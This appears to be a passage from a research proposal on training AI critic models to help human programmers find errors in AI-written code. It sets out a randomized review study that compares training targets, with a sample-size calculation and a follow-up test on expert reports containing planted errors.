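Researchers could train three critics, one for each target, from the same model and on the same programs. Hidden tests would show which programs are wrong and provide an input on which each of them fails. For the second target, the judge would be a model trained on human judgments, which the researchers would regularly update with new ones. They should compare the critics once with an equal number of critiques and once with an equal budget, because rewarding the reviser's success is cheap enough to allow much more training for the same money.

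Experienced programmers would then review new programs, half of them correct and half with natural errors. They would accept or reject each program and, if they rejected it, say what was wrong. They wouldn't see the tests or any revision. The researchers would randomly assign each review to one of these conditions:

- no help
- a critique from the untrained model
- a critique from one of the three trained critics
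- only the verdict from one of those critics

They would also record how accurate each critic's verdicts are with no person involved, to see whether the people add anything.

The researchers should report accuracy separately for correct and wrong programs, since a critic that makes people suspicious of everything would raise accuracy on wrong programs and lower it on correct ones. They should also check whether the fault a programmer names explains the failing input, and record how long each review takes. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, they would need about 1,250 reviews per condition, and somewhat more if each programmer reviews several programs. This is a lot of work, but a tiny fraction of what training on human judgments would require.

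If the critic trained on the reviser's success helped people as much as the one trained on confirmed faults, the reviser's success, the less expensive target, would be good enough for training critics to help people check AI work. If that critic's critiques produced the best revisions but didn't make people more accurate, developers would need one of the other targets for oversight. If people did just as well with only the verdict, neither critic's explanations would be helping them.

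The researchers should then repeat the test, without retraining the critics, on work that has no automatic tests, such as research reports in which experts have planted errors. Oversight most needs critics for this kind of work, so helping people check programs would not be enough. The researchers should also retest the same programmers after several weeks of practice, since the help that Jain and colleagues measured had disappeared by then.
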